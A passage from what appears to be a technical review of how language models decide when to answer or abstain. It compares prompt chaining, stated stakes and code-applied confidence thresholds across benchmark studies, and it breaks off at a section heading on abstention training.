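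The first part is present even when the estimator's probabilities are all exact. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases in three groups, the solver is right 87.2% of the time, so the ideal system would make no errors at 84% coverage. An estimator with exact probabilities would accept the 600 cases at 0.98 and the 240 at 0.85, but 5.7% of those answers would still be wrong, because nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones within a group.

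Bad ranking is the part a designer can address without replacing the solver. Rabanser and Papernot report that recalibrating the existing score had little effect on the ranking, and that only calibrators given richer features of each case improved it meaningfully. The second model that Kamath and colleagues trained is a calibrator of this kind. Removing passage length from its inputs reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, and removing the probabilities reduced it to 24.6%.

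## Separating the steps by prompting

A designer with only text access to a model can still separate solving, estimating confidence and abstaining by asking for each as a separate step. *Prompt chaining* gives each step its own call to the model and passes the output to the next. A *stepwise prompt* lists the same steps for the model to work through in a single reply. Wu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods is the main evidence on whether separation by prompting helps.

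### Four prompts

The test used 1,273 questions from MedQA, 1,531 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 448 from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Every question has four options and one right answer. The six models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model got the questions in four ways.

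- **No stakes.** The prompt asks for reasoning and an answer. It doesn't mention payoffs or offer the option to abstain.
- **Stakes stated.** The prompt adds the payoffs, tells the model to score as high as possible, and lets it abstain by answering "N".
- **Stepwise.** The prompt gives the payoffs and asks for an answer, a confidence from 0% to 100%, and a decision to submit the answer or not, all in one reply.
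- **Chained.** The first call is the same as the no-stakes prompt. The second shows the question and the chosen letter, and asks for a confidence straight away. The third adds that confidence and the payoffs, and asks for reasoning followed by a decision.

The chained model therefore receives the payoffs only in the third call. Wu and colleagues worded each prompt three ways and averaged the results. They divided each total score by the score for getting everything right, so the maximum is 1 and a system that always abstains scores 0.

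### Exam questions and gambles

Before comparing the prompts, they checked how three of the models behaved when told the payoffs. Under payoffs of (0, −1, 0), a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so a model can never gain by answering. On GPQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 42% of questions, GPT-4o on 7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 6%.

The models either couldn't calculate expected values or could but didn't. Wu and colleagues read 100 sampled replies and found an expected-value calculation in only 4. All 4 calculations were correct. The other 96 replies relied on rough judgement. In one, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −8 and abstaining 0. The model was 95% confident but concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, although answering had an expected score of 0.55.

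Wu and colleagues then removed the exam question. In the new task, one of four identical boxes contains a prize, and the model may open one box or none. The payoffs are the same, but the task needs no knowledge and the chance of success is plainly 25%. They wrote 100 versions, with temple doors or game-show curtains in place of boxes. Of 100 sampled replies to these gambles, 95 used expected values.

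| Payoffs | Abstained on GPQA | Abstained on gambles |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, 0) | 6–42% | 93–99% |
| (1, −8, 0) | 5–22% | 97–100% |
| (1, −4, 0) | 4–16% | 98–100% |
| (4, −1, 0) | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| (8, −1, 0) | 3–6% | 0–5% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1–2% | 0% |

The rows for (1, −8, 0) and (1, −4, 0) aren't fair comparisons, because a model should always decline those gambles but should answer a GPQA question if it has good reason to be confident. Of the other four rows, which are fair comparisons, only (0, −1, 0) shows a large difference.

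Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had each skill but failed to combine them.

### Scores with separate calls

If that explanation is right, giving each skill its own call should help. These are the average scores of the six models under (1, −8, 0):

| Prompt | GPQA | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | −3.66 | −0.62 | −0.41 |
| Stakes stated | −3.47 | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| Stepwise | −3.43 | −0.60 | −0.39 |
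| Chained | −1.31 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chaining gave the best average of the four prompts on every dataset, and also did so under (1, −4, 0). There, the average rose from −1.59 without stakes to −0.94 with chaining on GPQA, from 0.10 to 0.22 on MedQA, and from 0.22 to 0.32 on MMLU. The gains under (1, −8, 0) were much larger than the differences between wordings.

But under (1, −8, 0), the chained models as a group still did worse than a system that never answers on GPQA and MedQA, and barely better on MMLU. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that system, scoring 0.48 and 0.32 respectively on MedQA, and 0.33 and 0.31 on MMLU. No model beat it on GPQA, where GPT-4o came closest at −0.05.

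A percentage reduction in losses can hide the fact that a method still scores worse than abstaining on every question. Appier (2026), the advertising technology company where three of the five authors worked, says the method reduces "high-risk expected loss" by 60–70%. On GPQA, the score improved from −3.66 to −1.31, a 64% reduction in losses. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, a 100% reduction, and required no model calls.

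Wu and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on GPQA.

| Prompt | o3-mini, (1, −8, 0) | o3-mini, (1, −4, 0) | DeepSeek-R1, (1, −8, 0) | DeepSeek-R1, (1, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | −1.69 | −0.50 | −1.68 | −0.49 |
| Stakes stated | −1.74 | −0.54 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| Stepwise | −1.94 | −2.74 | −1.68 | −2.72 |
| Chained | −0.52 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.17 |

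Chaining again scored best of the four, but all the scores were still below zero. The two stepwise scores under (1, −4, 0) look wrong. A model that answered every question would score −2.74 only if it got about 25% right, which is the level of random guessing, but both models got about 70% right without stakes. They also scored higher under the harsher penalty. An error in extracting the answers from the replies seems more likely than such a large drop in accuracy, so these two scores are poor evidence against the stepwise prompt.

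### Better choices or fewer answers

Some of the gain from chaining may come from answering fewer questions. A model that answers a random share of the questions gets that share of the score it would get by answering all of them. On GPQA, answering a random 36% of the questions would have raised the average from −3.66 to −1.31, the same gain that chaining produced.

Random abstention can move a negative score towards zero but never above it, and it lowers a positive score. A chained score above both zero and the no-stakes score therefore suggests that the model chose well which questions to answer. By this test, chaining improved the choice of questions in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset under (1, −8, 0), and in 10 of 18 under (1, −4, 0). In the clearest case, GPT-4o's score on MedQA rose from 0.15 to 0.48 under (1, −8, 0), while random abstention would have lowered it.

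GPT-4o mini shows the opposite on GPQA. Let c be the share of all questions it answered correctly and w the share it answered wrongly. Its score is c − w/4 under (4, −1, 0) and c − w/8 under (8, −1, 0). The chained scores were 0.118 and 0.140. If the model made about the same choices under both, w is 0.176 and c is 0.162, so it answered only about 34% of the questions, although it should have answered them all.

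The same calculation for the two high-penalty settings gives a coverage of about 23%, with 43% of those answers right, compared with about 40% when the model answered everything. So the model abstained on most questions whatever the payoffs, and chose which ones to skip almost at random. Its score under (1, −8, 0) still rose from −4.39 to −0.97, the largest gain in the study. On MedQA, the calculation gives 70% coverage with 88% right, compared with 80% at full coverage, so there the model did distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

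### Why one prompt with three steps did not help

The stepwise prompt covers the same three steps as the chain but scored about the same as the prompt that only states the stakes. Wu and colleagues measured each skill separately under (1, −8, 0). They used GPT-4o mini to identify replies that calculated an expected value.

| Dataset and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Replies using expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
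| GPQA, stepwise | 46.2% | 0.341 | 8.9% |
| GPQA, chained | 47.5% | 0.305 | 50.1% |
| MedQA, stepwise | 81.7% | 0.214 | 4.4% |
| MedQA, chained | 81.9% | 0.273 | 41.7% |
| MMLU, stepwise | 83.5% | 0.201 | 10.9% |
| MMLU, chained | 84.1% | 0.197 | 54.1% |

Accuracy explains little of the difference. For a model that always answers, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.09 under these payoffs, so the higher accuracy on GPQA accounts for about 0.12 of the 2.12 gap. Calibration improved on GPQA, hardly changed on MMLU and got worse on MedQA. The large, consistent change was in the last step, where the chained models calculated far more often.

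Wu and colleagues suggest that models follow several instructions at once less reliably than one at a time. The order of the text may also matter. In a stepwise reply, the decision comes right after a justification of the answer and a high confidence estimate, so submitting the answer is the natural continuation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a partial exception. It calculated expected values in 50% of its stepwise replies on GPQA, and its score under (1, −8, 0) rose from −2.50 with the stakes stated to −1.76 with the stepwise prompt. Under (1, −4, 0), however, the stepwise prompt lowered its score from −1.06 to −1.48. Scores for the three wordings ranged from −1.02 to −2.15, so a designer who tried only one could have reached a different conclusion depending on which it was.

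### What the estimator gets to see

In the chain, the designer decides what to pass from one call to the next. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of the confidence call on MMLU. One showed the estimator the solver's full reasoning and its answer, and the other showed only the letter. Calibration was better with only the letter, and the final score was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. (One of the ten depends on reading a printed −0.258 as 0.258, the value that the paper gives elsewhere.)

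This is probably because the reasoning serves as an argument for the answer. A model that has picked the wrong drug has usually also written a fluent justification for it, and reading that may make an estimator more confident in the answer. If the estimator sees only "B", it has to look at the question afresh. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

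But hiding the reasoning accounts for only a small part of chaining's benefit. Under (1, −8, 0), the first wording of the stepwise prompt averaged −0.40 on MMLU. A chain that passed on the reasoning averaged −0.05, and one that passed on only the answer letter averaged 0.00.

### Why chaining loses points at low stakes

Under (4, −1, 0) and (8, −1, 0), a model should answer every question. The no-stakes prompt, which doesn't allow abstaining, had the highest average on all three datasets. Chaining lowered the averages by 0.02 to 0.05 because some models abstained anyway. Wu and colleagues found that runs with a higher share of abstentions lost more.

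The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost at most about 0.01, while GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.32 to 0.14 on GPQA under (8, −1, 0).

Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain when the stakes are low. The designer can tell whether the stakes are low enough from the payoffs and the number of options, without knowing anything about the model. But an agent that faces both low and high stakes then needs code outside the model to choose the prompt, which is already a simple decision rule.

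### Other explanations for the failure

The results of the gambling test suggest that models fail to combine skills, but they could have other causes, most obviously overconfidence. A model that believes it is 95% likely to be right should answer under (1, −8, 0), so a low rate of abstention there doesn't prove that it ignored the payoffs. But overconfidence can't fully explain the results under (0, −1, 0), because a model that is 99% confident should still abstain, and one that is 100% confident gains nothing by answering.

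Overconfidence probably explains much of the error that remains after chaining. GPT-4o calculated expected values in 98% of its chained replies on GPQA under (1, −8, 0) and scored −0.05. Under (1, −4, 0), with half the penalty, it scored −1.12. This would happen if the model stated a confidence of about 85% for most questions, which is too low to answer under the heavier penalty (threshold 88.9%) but high enough under the lighter one (80%). Its arithmetic would be correct in both cases, but only about half the answers it submitted under the lighter penalty would be right.

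Underconfidence can also raise a score. On MedQA, chaining raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.48. Since 81% of its answers were right, overconfidence can account for at most 0.19 of that error, so at least 0.29 must have come from confidence that was too low. The score still improved from −0.57 to −0.32, because excessive caution loses few points when errors are penalized heavily.

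The models may also be responding to the prompt's format. They have been trained on huge numbers of exam questions answered with a letter, while the gamble looks like a textbook probability exercise. The third call in the chain partially tests this, because it includes the full exam question and the models still calculated expected values in half of their GPQA replies. But in that call the model only has to answer yes or no, so there is little else to reason about. A fresh call that supplied the answer and the confidence but required the model to finish with A, B, C, D or N would help distinguish the two explanations.

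The gains are also only loosely related to the use of expected values. GPT-4o mini calculated them in 10% of its chained replies on GPQA and in under 2% on MedQA, yet it improved greatly on both. Its gain on GPQA came mostly from general caution, while on MedQA it got better at choosing which questions to answer. Looking at an answer again in a separate call seems to help even without the calculation.

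Finally, the payoffs may change the model's confidence, because in a stepwise prompt it has already read the penalties when it judges its answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, looked for this effect in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They first gave each model a description, such as a student's grades, and asked for the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out. In a fresh conversation, they added payoffs to the same description and asked for both a probability and an action.

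This design distinguishes two failures. A model may change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't fit the probability it gave in the same reply. Without further training, the small models did both. Acting against their own stated probability fits the idea that models fail to combine skills, even though these tasks required no exam answer. Prompt chaining guards against the shift in probability, because the call that produces the confidence doesn't mention the payoffs.

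### Whether the extra calls are worth it

A chain sends the question to the model three times, and each call must wait for the previous one. The second reply is only a number, so the total output is probably not much longer than a stepwise reply. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from extra computation alone, and the long reasoning of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did not replace that gain.

The scores give a rough limit on what a designer should pay for the two extra calls that chaining needs. For GPT-4o on MedQA under (1, −8, 0), chaining scored 0.32 more per question than the single prompt with stakes, so the extra calls are worth making if they cost less than about a third of the value of a correct answer. They easily meet that limit for a medical decision but may not for sorting product reviews. Under (1, −4, 0), the gain on the same questions was only 0.03. Where the chained score is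 below zero, as it was for every model on GPQA, not calling the model at all would score higher and cost less.

Wu and colleagues also suggest sampling several solutions in the first call, recalibrating the confidence after the second, and giving the model a calculator for the third.

### Evidence on newer models

Wu and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in March 2025, revised it in September 2025, and submitted it to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. ICLR (2026) had finished selecting papers by the end of March 2026, but the study appears to still be a preprint. No one seems to have repeated its comparison of stepwise and chained prompts on models from 2026.

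Related work reaches mixed conclusions about newer models. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes frontier models in late 2025 as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states the penalties, which suggests the original problem persisted. Yamin and colleagues, summarising earlier evaluations, call frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. Neither description comes from a test of prompt chaining.

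Yamin and colleagues did find a benefit from separate calls in small models. One model checked whether the prompt contained all the payoffs needed for a decision and passed complete cases to a second model, which made the decision. This arrangement had the highest overall accuracy for five of the six models tested. However, it divided the work differently from Wu and colleagues' chain, and both models were fine-tuned for their part.

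Wu and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions with numerical payoffs. In a hospital, the stakes usually appear in words, such as a note that the patient has a second serious illness. Someone would have to turn that note into a numerical penalty for the third call to use, or the model would have to estimate the severity itself.

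## Telling the model the stakes, or applying the threshold in code

In the last call of Wu and colleagues' chain, the model decides whether to submit the answer. One line of code can replace that call by comparing the confidence score with the threshold. Code applies the rule the same way every time, but it can use only the score. A designer can instead put the stakes in the prompt and let the model decide while it answers. In principle this could work better, because a model may have information about its own uncertainty that its reported score leaves out.

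### Stating the stakes in the prompt

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that models guess partly because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the payoff notation this is (1, 0, 0), which gives a threshold of 0, so a model gets the highest expected score by answering everything. Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the scoring of the main tests, because they thought a few extra tests for made-up facts would change little while the main tests still rewarded guessing.

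A penalty for errors is a poor guide to behaviour if the model can't see it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes writing the scoring rule into each question, which it calls an open rubric. The prompt can state a penalty for errors or an equivalent reward for abstaining, such as 0.75 points instead of a penalty of 3, or 0.9 instead of a penalty of 9. The paper's main test used rewards because the reward equals the threshold, which makes the incentive easier to understand.

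Some models do change their behaviour when the prompt states a rule. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2% when the prompt contained only the question. The older o4-mini got more right (20.6%) but also far more wrong (76.8%). When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

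These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing which questions to decline. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When instructed to guess, it answered another 61.7% of all the questions but got only about 9% of those right, which added 5.8 percentage points to its share of right answers. However, an instruction to always guess is easy to follow because the model doesn't have to compare its confidence with anything.

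### Four frontier models

In the main test, run in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered SimpleQA questions with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check outside the answering call. The model answers the question twice, then judges in a separate call whether the two responses are consistent. The system gives the first response if they are and abstains if they aren't.

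The table gives the average scores under payoffs of (1, −1, 0), where the threshold is 0.5.

| Model | Plain question | Stakes stated | Agreement check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the stakes helped all four models. The agreement check helped at least as much for three of them, even though the prompt didn't mention the stakes. Combining the two worked best for every model. The check needs three calls instead of one.

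All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a system that never answered would have scored higher.

The table's scores can be used to estimate roughly how the agreement check alone would do at a penalty of 3. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the plain questions right and 28% wrong. With the check, it got 61% right and 9% wrong, which would score 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.34. The same calculation gives about 0 for GPT-5, −0.09 for Grok 4 and −0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5. So for Gemini 3 Pro, the agreement check, which ignores the penalty, would have done better than the model did when told the penalty. At a penalty of 9, even Gemini 3 Pro would score about −0.20 with the check. The designer couldn't make the check stricter without comparing more than two responses.

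### Penalties from 0 to 100

RiskEval, the test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varies the penalty much more widely. The prompt gives the scores as 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong answer and 0 for "ABSTAIN", with λ between 0 and 100. The model has to give an answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply. The prompt doesn't include the threshold, λ / (1 + λ), so the model has to work that out. The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GPQA, GSM8K (school maths problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts).

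The models almost never abstained, and raising the penalty barely changed that. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, yet the models still answered nearly everything. Their stated confidence didn't change much with the penalty either. That is desirable, since the stakes don't affect whether an answer is right, but their decisions should have changed. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

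Because the models had stated their confidence, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* could also calculate what would have happened if code had made the decisions. The calculation sets aside the model's own choice and accepts an answer only if its stated confidence reaches the threshold. The scores are points divided by 1 + λ. On this scale, a system that answers a share k of the questions and gets a share a of those right scores

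k · (a − t)

A negative score therefore means that the accepted answers were right less often than the threshold requires. The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with own decisions | Score with threshold in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
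| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The threshold improved every model's score, but all ten stayed below the always-abstain baseline of 0. The rule corrects only a model's failure to act on its own confidence, not confidence that is too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 85% confidence on average but got only about 12% of the questions right. Since it scored −0.462, the rule must have accepted more than 46% of its answers, even though the threshold was always above 90%.

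GPT-5-nano gained the most because its confidence was so low that the rule blocked almost all its answers. This is clearest on GPQA at the same penalties, where the model answered nearly every question and the code then withheld nearly every answer. The model's own decisions matched the rule on only 0.5% of the questions. The rule raised its score from −0.274 to 0.000, which is what it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

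On GPQA, applying the threshold in code raised three models' scores above zero, to at most 0.007. On GSM8K, the problem was underconfidence. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% on these easy questions but got about 97% of them right, so the rule blocked many correct answers and lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002 at high penalties. Recalibration on labelled questions might have helped with both overconfidence and underconfidence, but RiskEval used the stated confidences unchanged.

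*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also acknowledges that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal estimate. The models may have answered because they were very confident internally. Their decisions would then be consistent with their internal estimates, but those estimates would be even more overconfident than the stated ones.

### One line about how to abstain

Dongsun Moon's preprint *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* examines whether a model that abstains often is following the stated threshold. The main test used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The questions were short and factual, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. The prompt offered a reward for abstaining, using Kalai and colleagues' wording.

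In half the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

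Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the model to abstain but gave no threshold produced a rate of 55%. A designer who tested only one threshold and saw 91% abstention could easily conclude that the model was responding to the stakes.

An unchanged abstention rate could still be consistent with the rule, because a model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain on nearly everything at all three thresholds. OLMo 3, one of the four models, abstained on 483 of 500 questions at 0.5 with the line in place, and got only 32% right when it had to answer. But recalibrated confidence scores showed that many of the 12 models' answers were good enough to give at 0.5. There was also little room for abstention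 to rise from 93%. Four of the eight other open models that Moon tested had more room, with abstention rates between 38% and 66%, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that declines a question at 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, because a stricter threshold can only rule out more answers. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one broke it on 40%. A model following the rule could do this only if the stated threshold changed its confidence.

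### When the model knows the probability

The models may have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. Moon tested this by showing a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asking it whether to submit the answer or abstain. For example, a model should submit an answer that has a 0.7 probability of being correct if the threshold is 0.5, but abstain if the threshold is 0.9.

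The models barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). When the prompt contained the same numbers but no question or answer, the average rose to 0.182. Wu and colleagues got a similar result with gambles, where models weighed the payoffs much better without the exam question.

A model may not use the probability it is given. Two of the four model families weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the supplied number, so their low scores may partly reflect disagreement between the two. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number, but its decisions still hardly changed with the threshold.

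Larger models did better on this test, but the skill didn't carry over to their own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. When they had to judge their own chance of being right, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Moving the threshold into code

Moon also built the external version. The solver is told never to abstain, so it answers every question. A fresh call gives a P(True) score for the answer, isotonic regression turns the score into a probability, and code compares the probability with the threshold. Any answer that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.75, so raising the threshold can never increase coverage. Stating the threshold in the prompt didn't guarantee this. The external version still doesn't guarantee a good overall score, because that depends on how accurate the probabilities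 are.

The table shows average scores over the 12 models for this arrangement and for the prompt with the extra line. The score is the gain over always abstaining when a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t.

| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, code | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, code | Score, prompt | Score, code | Score, ideal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
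| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At a threshold of 0.5, applying the threshold in code was clearly better for all 12 models. The prompt made the models far too cautious for such mild stakes, while the code let through many answers that were worth giving despite being less accurate on average. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, the code was slightly ahead, but both methods scored within 0.01 points of never answering.

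The advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When P(True) selected the same share of questions that the models answered under the prompt (7% to 9%), accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points higher, but the data are also consistent with no difference. Ideal selection, which gives only the right answers, would score 0.237 at a threshold of 0.5. P(True) missed most of the possible gain because it ranked the answers imperfectly.

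The external threshold needed recalibrated confidence scores. With raw P(True) scores, it did 0.1 points worse than the baseline when set to 0.75. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at the same threshold, Moon fitted recalibration maps on different numbers of labelled questions. The map fitted on 100 questions scored worse than never answering, the one fitted on 200 scored slightly better than never answering, and the one fitted on 2,540 scored only slightly higher than the one fitted on 200.

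### A threshold that fails on new questions

The results in the table come from a favourable setting, because Moon fitted each recalibration map on labels from four fifths of the questions and applied it to the rest of the same set. Moon then fitted the map on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right. It scored below the always-abstain baseline and 0.071 points below the prompt with the extra line. At 0.5 it also seemed to do worse than the prompt, although that difference could be due to chance.

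In the other direction, the map fitted on PopQA was too cautious when applied to TriviaQA. The external threshold still beat the prompt by 0.104 points at 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75. Both results probably occurred because the same P(True) score corresponds to higher accuracy on TriviaQA than on PopQA. Kamath and colleagues had found the same problem with questions from a new domain. Code applies the threshold exactly as written, even when the recalibration map is bad.

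Labels from one dataset can also mislead a designer who relies on prompts. Moon used the TriviaQA labels to choose between the prompt with the line, the prompt without it, and never answering. At 0.75, this method chose the prompt with the line for 11 of the 12 models and beat the transferred threshold on PopQA. At 0.5, it chose the prompt without the line for 10 of the 12 and did worse than the transferred threshold.

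### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training might make a small model follow a threshold when a prompt can't. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Some examples stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and the target response was the model's answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and an abstention otherwise. Other examples told the model to answer everything or gave no rule. The test included thresholds not used in training.

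The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, one of the two it was trained on. It should have answered more at 0.3, but it answered 17%. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9, the other trained threshold. At 0.75, it did no better than if it had never answered. It had learned to treat the two trained thresholds differently, but not what a threshold means. This may be partly because answering was correct for only 3.3% of the questions at 0.9, so the model mostly saw that threshold paired with abstention.

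The trained caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised coverage at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A designer could easily add such an instruction to a working system without thinking to test its effect on abstention, because it has nothing to do with risk.

A second version, trained on examples with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, behaved more sensibly. Its coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It beat the always-abstain baseline at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it hadn't seen in training, but not at 0.75. The line about short replies again made it less cautious. This version also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement.

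Moon also tried training the model's stated confidence instead of its decision, so that code could apply a threshold to it. On OLMo 3, two of the three training runs produced a model that stated 29% for almost every answer, which roughly corrects the average confidence but can't rank the answers. Both methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Training the decision raised that model's score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. This was a single run, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 doesn't apply to every model. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for one fixed penalty each could beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Those models were specialised for a single level of risk and didn't have to read it from the prompt.

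### Does confidence drive abstention?

Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that low confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it. They also found that large models abstain more when the prompt states a higher threshold. This seems to conflict with RiskEval and Moon's own results, where decisions hardly changed with the stakes.

Separating the effect of confidence from the effect of the stated threshold resolves part of the conflict. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, whatever the prompt says. Lowering its confidence in an answer from 70% to 50% would make it abstain, so its confidence causes its decisions. But raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 50% to 90% would change nothing, so telling this model the stakes has no effect.

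GPT-4o seems to have behaved somewhat like this. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, it abstained on 47% of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%. Very few of its answers should have had less than a 10% chance of being right, so its working threshold was probably well above the stated one. If larger models generally behave this way, stating a threshold moves the working threshold only part of the way toward it.

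In the small models that Moon tested, even the link between confidence and abstention was weak. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. But stated confidence was close to its maximum for most answers, so it may have been a poor measure of the information the models had when deciding whether to answer.

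I-CALM, a study by Zong and colleagues (2026), adds a result about rewards. Moon reports that models in that study responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A system that computed expected scores would have no such preference. Starting from (1, −1, 0), a designer can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 by increasing the error penalty to 3, or by leaving the penalty at 1 and giving 0.5 points for abstaining:

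(0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75

The finding also appears to contradict Moon's experiment, in which the stated threshold was the reward for abstaining and had almost no effect. Moon suggests that both results make sense if models respond to whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all, but only weakly to the size of the reward. This would fit the large effect of the line that tells a model how to abstain, since both the reward and that line make abstaining look like an acceptable reply. The same study found that an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering almost entirely.

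This doesn't settle why the four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds while the models in RiskEval did not. Size is one possible reason, since many of the RiskEval models were small or designed for speed. In Moon's tests on a harder version of SimpleQA, none of the four small models clearly abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75, unlike the frontier models. But RiskEval also included DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model, and it didn't abstain more at higher thresholds either.

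The wording may matter more. The RiskEval prompt stated only a penalty and then asked for the "best answer", which encourages the model to answer. Kalai and colleagues told the models outright to abstain below a given probability. They got similar scores in a small test that used penalties instead of rewards, which suggests that the difference between the two is not the whole explanation. Giving the same models both prompts on the same questions would help separate the effects of wording and size.

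These frontier models are all at least one generation old. UtilityBench provides the closest evidence on newer models, but its prompts gave no penalty or threshold. It therefore tested whether models could judge the stakes themselves, not whether they would follow stakes that a designer had set.

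## Training the solver and the abstention together or apart

If a designer can retrain a model, *abstention training* is another way to control when it abstains. It teaches the model to decide, while answering, when to say "I don't know". Most abstention training builds a single level of caution into the model, though Moon tried to teach small models to follow any threshold in the prompt, with mixed results. The alternative is to train the solver only to answer well and then apply an external threshold.

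### Labels and rewards for "I don't know"

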